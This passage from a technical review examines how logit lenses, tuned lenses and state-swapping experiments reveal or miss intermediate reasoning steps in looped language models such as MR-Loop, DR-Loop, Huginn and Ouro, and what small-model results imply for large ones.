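*Beyond the Training Horizon* has stronger causal evidence. In its main task, the prompt names a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to follow them to the final entity. Each relation is a permutation that the model learns in training. The models have three blocks and were trained on at most 11 relations, again with a loss only on the final answer.

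The study compared two designs. MR-Loop injects the prompt at every iteration, runs for as many iterations as the question has tokens, and gives its answer at a closing marker. DR-Loop receives the prompt once, and its number of training iterations varied randomly between two and eight, regardless of question length.

On questions with 14 relations, the logit lens at MR-Loop's closing marker decoded the next entity with 100% accuracy after every iteration. It almost never decoded that entity at the neighbouring relation tokens. In DR-Loop, each entity instead became readable at the token of the relation that produced it, and the readable region moved forward by one or two tokens per iteration. Entities 12 and 13, which were beyond the training range, still reached average probabilities of 0.90 to 0.92. Reading only the last token, as Lu and colleagues did with Huginn, would have missed DR-Loop's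 steps.

Swapping states confirmed that both models used the information the lens decoded. When the study replaced the state at MR-Loop's marker with one from another question, the model applied the next relation in the original question to the other question's entity. At the fourteenth step, this happened in 95.2% of cases. *Inside the Loop* mostly failed to get this kind of result, possibly because each of its cycles has its own arrows, whereas a relation in MR-Loop's questions means the same thing in every prompt.

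For DR-Loop, the donor had the same relations but a different starting entity. Replacing the state at the fifth relation with the donor's changed the next entity to the one the donor implied in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer in 73.4%.

#### Readable but no longer usable

DR-Loop also shows that a correct reading can mislead, because a state can decode to the right entity even when the model can barely use it to find the next one. The study took the state for the second entity when it first became readable (fresh) and again five iterations later (old), then copied each version to a later token, where the next relation should act on it. The old state still decoded to the right entity 96.9% of the time, but the probability of the correct next entity was only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for the fresh state. Adding the average difference between fresh and old states to the old state raised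 that probability to 0.698.

So the output head could still read the entity, but the next step could not use it in that form. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports a similar gap in a looped model that answers two-step questions. The model gave the correct middle entity a probability of nearly 1 after the first iteration, but still combined the two facts imperfectly.

### Right answers with no steps to find

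A blank reading can also be correct. In another task from *Beyond the Training Horizon*, the model repeatedly multiplies a running value by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. MR-Loop learned to handle unusually long sequences with a modulus of either 11 or 50. The lens recovered the running value with at least 95% accuracy from the third iteration on when the modulus was 11, but with 50 it recovered early values poorly and became reliable only near the end.

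Multiplying modulo 50 can make earlier values unnecessary, as in Liang and Pan's CODI problems. Permutations avoid this because they never send two different inputs to the same output, so they are better for testing a lens. However, a model could still combine several permutations before applying them.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) switched to permutations in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* after discovering that their looped models had learned a shortcut. The models were trained on chains of up to 40 facts and seemed to follow chains of 80. But replacing states one at a time in a 60-step example showed that the model had learned to guess the answer mainly from the last few relations.

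In a separate experiment with two-step questions, they used the logit lens to track a model during training. The model ran four blocks twice. Early on, it answered its training questions, but the lens couldn't reliably decode the middle entity, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers. Later, the middle entity became readable at the first relation's token, and the model began to answer new questions. Finally, it could also combine facts it had never needed to combine in training.

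For the causal test, Kohli and colleagues corrupted the first half of the question and restored the original state at the first relation's token. Restoring it at any layer of the first iteration helped recover the answer. The lens had therefore decoded a step that the model used, and had decoded little when the model was probably reciting from memory. In an ordinary eight-layer transformer, however, the lens could also decode the middle entity for unfamiliar facts, even though the model never managed the second step.

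### How training changes the readings

Ouro and Huginn differ in too many ways to show what deep supervision does to a lens. Massoli and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison, using small looped models that memorised facts about invented people, such as their employers and birth cities. They scored each readout in bits. Zero means no better than guessing uniformly among the possible values, and the models' final states scored about 8.9. These are the scores after the first iteration:

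| Training loss | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| On the last iteration only | −94.1 to −1.2 | −0.6 to 5.3 |
| On every iteration | about 8.9 | about 8.9 |

A large negative score means that the lens gave a wrong answer high probability. The tuned lens, which Massoli and colleagues trained on the correct answers, recovered some of the facts that the logit lens missed. But the tuned lens also improved greatly when the models were trained with a loss on every iteration, so the extra loss seems to have made the models retrieve facts earlier, as well as making their states easier to decode. Those models also had a separate normalisation step for each iteration, so the loss may not explain all of the improvement.

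The number of iterations a model is trained to use affects how many steps it completes in each one. Zhang and colleagues trained models to combine a list of rearrangements of four objects and report the running result at every position. The models completed one result per iteration when they had as many iterations as items, two when they had half as many, and four when they had a quarter as many. When the researchers altered a state, they damaged only the results that the model hadn't finished, and the boundary between finished and unfinished results moved along the list at the pace they had measured. The pace is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of decoding.

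One model can move a different number of hops per iteration on different questions. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained a model with eight iterations on eight-hop walks, using a loss only on the final answer. The decoded node moved mainly one hop per iteration on some cycles and mainly two on others, then stayed at the answer.

### What carries over to large models

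If a lens can miss intermediate steps in a model of a few million parameters that does nothing else, then failing to find them in Huginn is weak evidence that they aren't there. A lens's success on a small model is less informative about Huginn, for several reasons.

*Inside the Loop* used a vocabulary of 18 tokens, and each node had only one name. A language model can represent a number as either "80" or "eighty", and tens of thousands of other tokens could rank above both.

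The small models' output heads also had unusually relevant training. Although the loss never labelled an intermediate node, every node was the final answer to some shorter question. MR-Loop was also trained on short questions with few iterations, so its head learned to decode each entity at about the iteration where that entity would appear in a longer question. This may be why the lens worked so well on MR-Loop and so poorly in *Inside the Loop*, where the head only received states from the last iteration. Huginn's head was trained at many depths, but it was trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, which is rarely an intermediate result in an arithmetic problem.

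The small models also needed only one algorithm. *Inside the Loop* trained them on every number of hops, with a correct node for every step. It does not claim that the orderly sequence would form without those conditions. Huginn and Ouro learned from general text and may solve similar-looking questions in different ways. Zhang and colleagues left both models out of their study because differences in tokenisation and answer format would confound the timing measurements.

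Wu and colleagues trained Ouro on a task with known steps, each of which deletes the leftmost pair of neighbouring antonyms from a list of words. When the loss covered each deletion in turn, the decoded answer advanced by one deletion per iteration. Ouro trained with a loss only on the requested answer at the end got 255 of 256 questions right by the third iteration, although some required four deletions. Training can evidently make a large looped model's steps decodable in order, but only the loss on each deletion rewarded this.

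The coda lens remains untested in this setting because these small models have no coda. A small version of Huginn trained on permutations, with a prelude, a coda and random depth, would let researchers compare the coda lens, the logit lens and a probe on the same known steps.
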